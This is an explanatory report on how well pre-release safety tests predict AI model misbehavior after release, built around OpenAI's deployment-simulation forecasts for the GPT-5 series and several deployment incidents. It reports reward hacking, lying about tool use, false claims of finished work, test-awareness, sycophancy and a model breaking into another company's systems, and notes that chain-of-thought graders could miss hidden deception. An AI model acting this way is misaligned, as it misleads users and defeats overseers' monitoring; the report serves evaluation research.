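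Model behavior can also depend on the length of a conversation. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that seven open models were least safe when a harmful request came at the start, and that safety improved by 9% to 52% as they completed more ordinary tasks beforehand. A test that opens with the harmful request will therefore overstate misbehavior in long sessions. The overstatement stays constant if session lengths do, but if a product attracts more people with a single quick task, misbehavior in deployment will become more frequent without any change in the test result. Memory between conversations has a similar effect. OpenAI tests Astra on some self-harm and violence prompts with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, which a test of isolated conversations would leave out.

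Developers sometimes keep changing a model after outsiders have tested it. The outside evaluator Apollo Research had three days with a version of Astra that OpenAI describes as near-final and representative. Models may also change after release under the same name. GPT-5.2 failed 2.1% of the hard prompts on hate in the GPT-5.4 system card and 7.3% in the GPT-5.5 card, which takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of older models. An updated model could explain the difference, but so could a changed grader or ordinary variation between runs. Using the later figure would raise GPT-5.2's ratio of test rate to deployed rate from 120 to about 410, and most of the change in the gap for hate would then fall between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

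Grading errors alone can change the gap between test results and behavior after release. GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of the hate prompts, more than twice GPT-5.4's rate. OpenAI found that the score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Because of this labeling mistake, a developer who based a forecast on the score would have predicted that hateful replies would double.

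Even if evaluators use the same grader before and after release, its false alarms can distort the deployed rate far more than the test rate, because they add to a rate instead of multiplying it. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 acceptable replies, which adds about 10 per 100,000 to each rate. If the true deployed rate is also 10 per 100,000, correcting the grader will halve the measured rate from 20 to 10 per 100,000. The same correction will lower a stress-test rate of 10% by only about 0.01 percentage points.

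Finally, a model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. If Astra detects tests more often than its predecessor and is more careful when it does, its rate of misbehavior will fall more in tests than in deployment. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, 9.6% of Astra's runs contained reasoning about being evaluated, compared with 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This seems to have had little effect on the comparison between the two models, since Astra's advantage remained when OpenAI excluded those runs.

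### Other reasons for a miss

Even when the gap has not shifted, a forecast may be wrong because the test was too small. If a model's true failure rate is 4%, a test of 100 prompts will usually produce between one and seven failures, and the estimated gap can vary by chance as a result. These errors can fall above or below the true value and shrink as the tester adds prompts, unlike the errors after a location shift.

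Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, separates sample size from two other requirements. The test prompts have to represent the prompts the model will receive in use, and passing has to reflect a general property of the model rather than practice on similar prompts. Adding more prompts helps only with sample size. To check for the effects of practice, OpenAI generated half of the fixed jailbreak prompts in Astra's tests with an attacker model that it had not used in training.

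A badly designed test is usually bad from the first release on, so an earlier comparison with deployment may reveal the fault. One common fault is saturation, when models pass a test so easily that the score stops changing. OpenAI said that recent models passed its older standard test for prohibited content almost perfectly and that the test no longer gave a useful signal. OpenAI's hard prompts on extremism have the same weakness. All four ChatGPT models failed 0.0% of them, while the rate in deployment went from 0.1 to 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000. The gap between the test and deployment rates changed each time, but the test could not have registered a change in the model's behavior if there was one.

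A bad design can't be cleanly separated from a shift when a developer builds a test from the failures of its current models, because the design itself changes the gap between test results and ordinary use for the next model. The current models do badly on the test by construction, so a successor that is equally safe in ordinary use can still score better. OpenAI acknowledges this for its fixed jailbreak prompts, which it designed to defeat earlier models.

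If nobody has measured a behavior in testing, there is no test rate to compare with its rate after release. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator and acted as if it had searched the web. OpenAI was not yet tracking this behavior, so the failure was one of coverage, which calibration could not have corrected.

### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to AI models, the econometric argument has four premises:

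1. People use evaluation results as forecasts of behavior in deployment.
2. An unrealistic test does not by itself make those forecasts fail.
3. A change in the test-deployment gap does.
4. New releases change the gap.

If all four hold, a test that worked well for earlier models can give misleading results for the next one, even though the test itself is no worse.

The first premise holds for release decisions, which depend on a belief about how often a behavior occurs in everyday use. It does not hold for every published score. Kaur adds that regulators have begun to treat evaluations as their main evidence. The premise is false, and the argument does not apply, when a developer uses a stress test only to find faults to repair.

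Good evidence supports the second premise. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, and had newer models write the final replies. The conversations were years out of date and came from people who had agreed to have their chats published in exchange for free access. The resulting forecasts still had an average factor error of only 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. They also correctly indicated which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time.

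Unrealistic tests are more likely to mispredict a model's behavior when use changes after release. A test that leaves out long conversations, tools or other languages loses little accuracy as long as their share of real use stays the same. When that share grows, the omission starts to cause errors, as leaving out the interest rate did in the British money-demand model after 1984.

The third premise is partly arithmetic, since a forecast that assumes the old gap will be off by however much the gap has changed. But if the gap has changed by a factor of two or three at every release, another change of that size is ordinary inaccuracy rather than forecast failure.

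A more flexible method than assuming a constant gap has the same problem. Williams and colleagues fitted lines of the form log *r* = α log *x* + β, which reduces to a constant gap when α is 1. For help with non-violent crimes, the hard-prompt rate was 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% for three earlier models, and GPT-5.4 then failed none of the prompts. The fitted line predicted a deployed rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4, only slightly below the previous model's 13.2. A single result cannot show whether the gap had changed or GPT-5.4 had reached the limit of what the test could measure.

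The fourth premise is often but not always true. Williams and colleagues give test and deployed rates for nine kinds of prohibited content and four models. Excluding extremism and the case in which GPT-5.4 failed no prompts leaves 23 steps from one model to the next. The gap between the two rates changed by a median factor of 1.8, and by more than a factor of two in ten steps. Deployed rates were steadier, with a median change of a factor of 1.4. In 15 of the 23 steps, a developer would have predicted the new deployed rate more accurately by ignoring the test and assuming that the old deployed rate would continue. Some of the change in the gap is surely noise from low test rates, so these figures overstate how much the underlying gap changed. They still give little reason to assume a constant gap without checking.

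### Objections

Economists who study location shifts usually have long series. The UK unemployment model used about 150 years of data, whereas Williams and colleagues had only three earlier models from which to forecast GPT-5.4. Three values are too few to estimate how much a gap normally varies, so nobody can say with confidence that a fourth is unusual. Measuring 20 behaviors at each release helps less than it seems to, because one new system prompt or grader can change many of them together. The shortage of data weakens any diagnosis of a particular miss, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic. It also gives developers a reason to publish both rates for every release, so that a longer record accumulates.

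Another objection is that the simple derivations assume a quantity that can rise or fall without limit, while rates must stay between 0% and 100%. The upper limit hardly matters for deployed rates of a few per 100,000, but it matters for stress tests, where a rate of 90% cannot double.

A test rate of zero is more troublesome because zero has no logarithm. The usual remedy is to add half an event, which turns zero events on 100 prompts into a rate of about 0.5% and zero events on 1,000 prompts into about 0.05%. The calculated gap would then differ by a factor of ten between the two tests, even for the same model with the same deployed rate. Developers should not read much into a change in the gap when the test rate is near either limit.

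The strongest objection is that developers choose many of the changes themselves. OpenAI knows when it is about to change a system prompt, whereas the Bank of England did not choose when the 2008 recession would start. Castle and colleagues list six conditions for forecasting a break. The break must be predictable, relevant information must exist, and the forecaster must have it in time. The forecasting model must already use that information, there must be a workable way to select the model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful. A developer planning a new system prompt easily meets the first three conditions and can often meet the others by testing the new model with the new prompt. OpenAI's workplace tests did this for the confirmation policy. They also show why it is necessary, because the policy's effect on the old model was a poor guide to its effect on the new one.

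Developers can therefore avoid forecast failures caused by planned changes, and they have little excuse for testing one configuration and releasing another. The objection is weaker for changes that depend on other people. A more capable model may attract new kinds of work, other companies may connect new tools to it, and a news event may change what people ask. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that forecasts would stay accurate if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* has a similar limit. Its training method reduced forecast errors even when the prompts changed, but the team had trained the model on samples of the prompts they expected in deployment.

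### Where the analogy is loose

The econometric theory applies to AI releases by analogy. The bias calculation carries over because it requires only an old average, a new average and a forecast centered on the old one. Equilibrium correction carries over less well because no known mechanism returns the gap between testing and deployment to a normal value after a release. The measurements are also less uniform than a data series for output or unemployment. Between system cards, OpenAI went from tracking six kinds of misbehavior in coding work to tracking eleven, and it warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

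Future requests may not even have a stable distribution that past requests can reveal. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that conversation history alone cannot identify the process behind what users will write next. A developer who treats past conversations as a sample of future ones has to assume that the two are connected and defend that assumption for the intended use. Economists make a similar assumption about the economy, but they have decades of data that can show them when it fails.

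Forecasts also affect which outcomes developers can observe. A developer who sees a high predicted rate of unwanted behavior may retrain the model, add a filter or cancel the release. Central banks act on their forecasts too, but the economy produces figures whatever they decide. An unreleased model has no rate in deployment to compare with the forecast, so the record covers only models that a developer considered safe enough to release.

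## Predicted and realized misbehavior rates in the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues compared forecast and realized misbehavior rates for the ChatGPT releases GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They forecast each model's behavior from conversations with an earlier model, starting with GPT-5. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The team compared its own method, deployment simulation, with forecasts based on OpenAI's hard prompts and with the previous-rate forecast, which assumes that a new model will misbehave as often as the one before it.

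### How deployment simulation works

The developer draws a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each sampled message, it deletes everything that follows in the conversation, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to fix a spreadsheet formula and then to explain the fix. If the sample includes the second request, GPT-5.4 receives both requests and GPT-5.2's first answer, then writes the explanation.

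An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet, and the developer adds any important ones to its list. The developer then chooses a fixed grader for each kind on the list, counts the replies it flags, and uses the resulting rate directly as the forecast. If the grader for hate flags 25 replies in 100,000, the developer predicts 25 per 100,000 after release.

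After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. It checks whether the list omitted any important kind of misbehavior, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were to the actual ones.

In effect, the method tries to eliminate the gap between testing and deployment. It uses real conversations, with ordinary and hard requests in the same proportions as in recent traffic. Because the conversations are real, GPT-5.2 classified them as tests about as rarely as it did live traffic. But the method simulates only one reply, so it can't show how users would have adapted to the new model over a longer exchange, although the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments.

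### The design and the registered predictions

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the other models. Of the 20 tracked behaviors, 11 are mainly kinds of prohibited or harmful content, such as hate and help with violent crime. Eight are misaligned actions, such as inventing a tool's output, and the last is reasoning in which the model mentions that it is being tested. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply. For misaligned actions, it could also read the graded model's chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer.

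The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered three hypotheses:

- Deployment simulation predicts the rates of all 20 behaviors better than the previous-rate forecast.
- It predicts the rates of nine kinds of prohibited content better than forecasts calibrated from the hard prompts.
- No new kind of misaligned behavior appears in ChatGPT above a rate of about 3 per 100,000.

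When the team replaced their March forecasts with the more realistic April set, they kept the same behaviors, measurement period, hypotheses and tests.

After looking at the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in the registered comparisons. They had miscalculated the hard-prompt forecasts, which improved once corrected. They had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts (statements the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise) as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate turned out to be 322.3, so the copying error had made the previous-rate forecast look much worse than it was.

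Williams and colleagues report the results at all three stages:

| | March forecasts | April forecasts | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation beats previous rate | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| p-value | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Simulation beats calibrated hard prompts | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| p-value | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. For each behavior, the team subtracted the rival forecast's score from the simulation's score, then averaged the differences. If neither method is better, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. With nine behaviors there are 512 possible combinations of signs, and 24 of them favor simulation at least as strongly as the observed one, which gives a p-value of 24/512, or 0.047.

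The comparison with the hard prompts therefore favors simulation, but the team corrected the data after seeing the outcomes and says the result should not count as confirmatory. The comparison with the previous rate does not support simulation at any stage.

### How the hard prompts did

The simplest test of an evaluation is whether it correctly predicts that a behavior will become more or less common. The hard prompts and the simulation both gave predictions for nine kinds of prohibited content at three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the deployed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The hard prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven of the 13, about as many as expected by chance, and the simulation did so in 12.

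Simulation was right and the hard prompts were wrong in five cases, and the reverse never happened. Three of the five concern extremism, where every model passed every hard prompt, so the test predicted no change and the team counted that as a miss. The other two concern help with violent crime. GPT-5.1 failed those prompts more than twice as often as GPT-5 (4.1% against 1.8%), but its rate in deployment was lower (19.7 per 100,000 against 35.2). Excluding extremism, the hard prompts were right in seven of ten cases and simulation in nine. Simulation's advantage is real but rests on few cases, and more than half of it comes from the extremism prompts that every model passed.

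Both methods failed to predict a rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2. The hard-prompt failure rate fell from 6.6% to 3.9% and the simulated rate from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000, while the deployed rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, so neither method predicted them reliably.

To forecast a rate as well as a direction, the team used the lines it had fitted to the three earlier models' hard-prompt scores and deployed rates. A slope of 1 would mean that halving the failure rate on the test halves the deployed rate, and a slope of 0 would mean that the score doesn't help predict the deployed rate. For two kinds of content, including sexual content, the published rates give a negative slope, so models with better scores misbehaved more in use. The slope for sexual content is about −1. GPT-5.4 failed more of these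 prompts than GPT-5.2 had, so the line predicted that the deployed rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but it rose to 110.2.

The conversion was least accurate where GPT-5.4 had a perfect score. For extremism, it predicted 0.1 per 100,000 and the outcome was 4.6, but the earlier models had also shown zero failures, so there was no variation to fit a line to. For help with non-violent crime, where the earlier scores did vary, the forecast was 0.7 and the outcome was 11.4, about 16 times higher. The fitted slope was about 0.8. The half-event adjustment turned GPT-5.4's perfect score into a small positive failure rate, which, judging by the forecast, was about 0.16%, roughly one-fiftieth of the lowest rate used to fit the line.

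More data might improve the conversion, but the negative slopes suggest that a shortage of data is not the only problem, because for some behaviors the scores ranked the earlier models in the wrong order.

### Simulation against the previous rate

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues published the final forecasts and outcomes for all 20 behaviors. The rates below are per 100,000 replies, and the previous rates include the half-event adjustment.

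| Behavior | Simulation | Previous rate | Calibrated hard prompts | Realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.1 | 3.5 | | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Graphic violence | 11.5 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
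| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | | 35.2 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | | 246.8 |
| Claimed real-world experiences | 15.4 | 49.0 | | 34.5 |
| False claims of finished work | 281.2 | 256.0 | | 259.1 |
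| Claimed background work | 12.1 | 16.0 | | 8.3 |
| Remarks on being tested | 2.7 | 10.3 | | 2.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | | 17.6 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | | 206.8 |

Simulation predicted some of these rates very well. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, and simulation predicted 198. It also correctly predicted large falls in needless requests for confirmation and in remarks on being tested. But the previous rate was a nearly perfect predictor for concealed uncertainty and false claims of finished work, which hardly changed. The median factor error, calculated from the table, was about 1.5 for both methods.

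Across all three releases and 20 behaviors, the logarithms of the predicted and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91. This makes the predictions look better than they are, because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others and stay so from model to model, so any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcomes. For GPT-5.4, the previous rates alone have a correlation of about 0.87 with the realized rates.

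The formal comparison used the likelihood score. For a forecast *p* and a realized rate *q*, the score per reply is:

−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

A lower score is better. For rare behaviors, the penalty for a forecast that is too low by a given factor is roughly proportional to the true rate, *q*. Predicting half the true rate therefore adds about 100 times as much to the score for a behavior that occurs in 300 of 100,000 replies as for one that occurs in 3, so a few common behaviors determine the average. Simulation scored much worse than the previous rate on fabricated facts and better by almost as much on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts, simulation would have had the better average over the other 19 behaviors. The miscopied rate was also for fabricated facts, and correcting it changed the method with the better April average from simulation to the previous rate.

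Simulation did better on behaviors whose rates changed more. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the deployed rates of 11 of the 20 behaviors rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation had the lower factor error for eight of those 11, but for only three of the other nine. OpenAI argues that large changes are the most important to predict before a release, which is reasonable, since a developer gains little from a forecast that rates will stay about the same.

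However, the cases can be split this way only after the outcome is known. The split also puts the previous-rate forecast at a disadvantage, because it guarantees a factor error of at least 1.5 in all 11 cases. A developer who sees a simulated increase has to decide whether it is real, and the comparison by outcome doesn't help with that decision. For harassment, the simulation predicted a large improvement, from the previous rate of 56.0 to 36.5, but the realized rate was 63.4.

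The team says it got the overall result because many rates hardly changed and the simulation had a fixed bias. The bias matters less for predictions of direction, because the team made those by comparing simulations of the new and old models, and an error that affects both equally cancels out.

### Errors from the environment and from the mix of conversations

A simulated rate can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated environment makes the model behave differently from the real product. To separate the two, the team ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own deployment. Let *F* be the original forecast, *S* the rate in this later simulation and *R* the realized rate. Then:

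log(*F*/*R*) = log(*F*/*S*) + log(*S*/*R*)

*F*, *S* and *R* all come from the same model. *F* and *S* also share the same simulated environment, so any difference between them is due to the conversations. *S* and *R* come from the same kind of conversations, so the difference between them is due to the environment. These two differences can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the forecast's total error can be smaller than either one.

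The largest errors came mainly from the environment. The team calculates that with a perfect environment, the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this.

This finding suggests that change alone does not explain why forecasts fail. Users' requests changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the unrealistic test environment contributed more to the worst misses. If an unrealistic environment distorted every model's rate by the same factor, a developer could measure the distortion on the old model and correct the new model's forecast. The raw forecasts did not include this correction. The finding may not hold for a model with very different abilities or tools.

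### Calculator hacking

The least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's term for using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The behavior was first seen in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reports that it was that model's most frequent misaligned behavior.

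Simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The previous-rate forecast, which used GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, was too low by a factor of only 3.2. A developer who relied on the simulation would have expected the rate to fall by about 85% from GPT-5.2's, but it roughly tripled.

The team attributes the error mainly to the environment. If differences in the conversations never caused an error larger than a factor of about 2.5, the environment must account for a factor of at least eight here. The behavior requires a browser, so a simulation with slightly different tools could plausibly suppress it, but the team does not identify the exact cause. They concede that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

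Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at discovering misbehavior. The team's audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment found the behavior, so it would have revealed the problem before release. This was a retrospective test on one fairly common behavior, so it is weak evidence of how well the audit would find others. A simulation can evidently reveal that a behavior exists and still badly misestimate its frequency in a later model.

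The registered prediction about new misbehavior held for GPT-5.4, in the sense that an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type. The threshold was 2.86 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a behavior would appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit recognizes any new type that appears at least ten times, which the team did not test directly.

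### Drift within one deployment

The rate of a typical behavior drifted more within one deployment than it changed between models, although the previous-rate forecast and the simulation both treat the old model's deployment as one period with one typical rate. The change of model made the larger difference only for the behaviors that varied most, roughly the top quarter. The team left GPT-5.4 out of this analysis because its data covered too short a period.

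Because of the drift, the age of the conversations matters. The forecast used GPT-5.2 conversations from December 11 to January 31, while the outcomes for GPT-5.4 came from March 12 to 26. The newest conversation used in the forecast was almost six weeks older than the first outcome.

The team chose a long window, hoping to cover more kinds of use and even out seasonal effects. They now think the most recent conversations might have been better. Economic forecasters face the same trade-off after a structural break, when a short, recent sample is noisier but closer to current conditions.

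### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't run this kind of simulation on ChatGPT's private traffic, but the public WildChat conversations are a somewhat less accurate substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined more closely where the substitute works by replaying about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and grading the replies for 19 kinds of misbehavior.

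In 95% of cases, the predicted rate was within a factor of about 11 of the realized rate. That is a wide margin, but the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts could still separate common failures from rare ones. The forecasts also reflected differences between models. The rank correlation between models' predicted and realized rates, calculated separately for each behavior, averaged 0.57. GPT-5.1's predicted rate of calculator hacking was similar to its realized rate, although the original conversations were with models that had never done it.

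The forecasts were much worse for six behaviors involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools and misreporting finished work. WildChat contains little of this kind of use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report factor errors about 37 times as large for these six behaviors as for the rest. The same post gives an average error of 3.6 for all the misaligned behaviors, including these six, so the two figures can't both be simple averages. The finding that forecasts were worse for these six is more trustworthy than the reported size of the gap.

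Outside testers also usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviors only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's reasoning.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits with invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). Ordinary chats may reveal a tendency toward serious misbehavior, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, and Sheahan and Carroll do not claim to know which. They had no realized rates for the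 other companies' models, so this agreement between two tests does not show that either predicts behavior in deployment.

### Simulating coding agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which may depend on files or services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk the damage that the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex.

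The simulating model had access to the original run, including its tool responses, as well as a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. To test the realism, a judge model was shown the real and simulated versions of the same final turn and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team refined the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so the final figure reflects a judge that had also been refined.

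When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks this way, its misbehavior rates were close to those in the real traffic. This comparison tests the replay environment but not the forecast for a new model, because the replay used the same model and tasks as the real traffic.

### Later forecasts and missing outcomes

OpenAI has continued to publish simulated rates in its system cards. The April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 included forecasts for ChatGPT, among them the 56 harassing replies per 100,000, and a first simulation of internal coding work. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, almost entirely in minor ways. Serious misbehavior occurred in 0.01% of turns for both models. The ChatGPT simulation suggested that fabricated facts would become more common, but OpenAI suspected that it was causing false alarms by removing personal details from the conversations.

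By July, GPT-5.5 had been in use for more than two months, long enough in principle to check these forecasts. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no fair check was feasible because the company had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. OpenAI promises to prioritize such checks in future cards.

The same card forecasts 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the simulation showed no significant difference between that model and GPT-5.5. The earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 was 56 per 100,000. Readers can't tell from the two cards whether the earlier forecast was several times too high or the new procedure counts far fewer replies as harassment.

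For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted about the same amount of prohibited content overall as for GPT-5.5. It found a 40% increase in sexual content and a roughly 40% decrease in harmful replies about mental health. Among misaligned behaviors, it predicted that concealed uncertainty would fall by 10% and false claims of finished work by about 30%. OpenAI selected these changes using a test with a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm for each behavior, and did not correct for the number of behaviors it tested. One or two of the reported changes could therefore be due to chance.

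The card reports that, as a check on the environment, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the results with its real rates. The simulated rates were off by a median factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior, and several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be noise. The simulation showed no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol. But the earlier version of the method had badly underestimated that behavior, so this is weaker evidence that it has disappeared than a zero in real traffic would be.

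OpenAI came closest to publishing realized rates for coding work done inside the company. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and the card reports "increases of similar magnitude" in monitored internal use but gives no rates. Some of the replayed tasks came from internal use of a nearly finished GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction did not rely only on the older model's traffic.

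In August, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 for ChatGPT. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for this update, reports a conventional test whose results differed from real use, though it has no section on deployment simulation. In long conversations with a simulated adversarial user, 90.1% of the new Sol's replies about self-harm were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies on the subject in experiments with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

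In September, the forecast for GPT-6 Astra, again for internal coding work, was 53% fewer serious flags than for GPT-5.6 Sol (34 against 73). If the flags are treated as independent, these counts are consistent with a true decrease of anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so it is fairly certain that the rate fell but unclear by how much. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was somewhat easier to recognize than the best one in the research paper.

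The card's sections on model safety and alignment contain no simulated forecast for ChatGPT and no follow-up on the predictions made for GPT-5.6. OpenAI describes the coding result as a signal about risk inside the company, because employees use Codex differently from customers. GPT-5.4 thus appears to be the latest model for which OpenAI has published a full set of forecasts alongside the realized rates.

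### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI built the models, ran the simulations, wrote the graders and measured the outcomes. The study is more credible because OpenAI published the results that went against its method, including two corrections that weakened its case. Still, nobody outside the company can repeat the work, because the conversations are private. Outside researchers can use public data to test the general approach, but not to check the published rates.

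The team filtered the traffic the same way for the forecasts and the outcomes, so leaving out business accounts and other groups doesn't make the comparison unfair. But a close match between them doesn't show how the model behaves for a company that uses it to process contracts.

Grader errors create a similar problem. Suppose a grader misses half of all harassing replies, both in the simulation and after release. If the true rate is 60 per 100,000, a good simulation will predict 30, and the measured rate after release will also be 30. The factor error will be 1, which indicates a perfect prediction, although the true rate is twice the predicted one. Using the same grader for the prediction and the measurement is the right way to test the simulation, but it hides any error that affects both equally.

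This problem is most serious for deception, which the graders often detect from the chain of thought. If a future model's chain of thought stops revealing deception, the predicted and realized rates will both fall, and the forecast will look accurate even though the deception continues. For an independent check, human reviewers or graders that rely on other evidence would need to examine a sample of the replies that the usual graders passed.

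## Documented cases of deployed models departing from their tests

Developers have published accounts of incidents in which a deployed model behaved worse than they expected. These accounts contain few rates like those OpenAI published for the GPT-5 series, but more detail about causes. The possible diagnoses are a location shift, a behavior nobody measured, a change made after testing, and a warning the developer overruled or accepted.

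| Case | Time in use | How the developer learned of it | Main diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | April 24–29, 2025 | Monitoring and user feedback | Unmeasured behavior, warning overruled |
| Extremist posts by Grok | 16 hours, July 7–8, 2025 | The developer saw the posts | Change after testing |
| Weaker safeguards in long ChatGPT conversations | Not published | Experience in use | Possible location shift |
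| Infrastructure bugs affecting Claude | August 5 to mid-September 2025 | User reports | Changes after testing |
| Goblin metaphors in ChatGPT | November 2025 to at least April 2026 | Users and staff | Unmeasured behavior |
| Decline of Claude Code | March 4 to April 20, 2026 | User reports | Changes after testing |
| File deletions by GPT-5.6 | From July 2026 | User reports | Warning accepted |

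The table leaves out the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), the break-in happened while OpenAI was evaluating the models, so there was no deployment behavior to compare with a test.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

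OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before the release. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts instead of live users, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly concerned malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and usage.

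OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI had researchers working on problems related to sycophancy, but no evaluation used for launch decisions tracked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

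OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In an early assessment, OpenAI attributes the problem to combining several training changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem more generally to too much focus on short-term feedback.

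OpenAI's A/B test missed the model's sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the replies. The test used real people having real conversations, so an unrealistic environment can't explain the miss. Approval may have been a fair guide to quality in earlier updates, but once training rewarded approval directly, the model could earn more of it through flattery. OpenAI had not been tracking sycophancy, so it had no data series in which to detect a shift in the gap between approval and quality.

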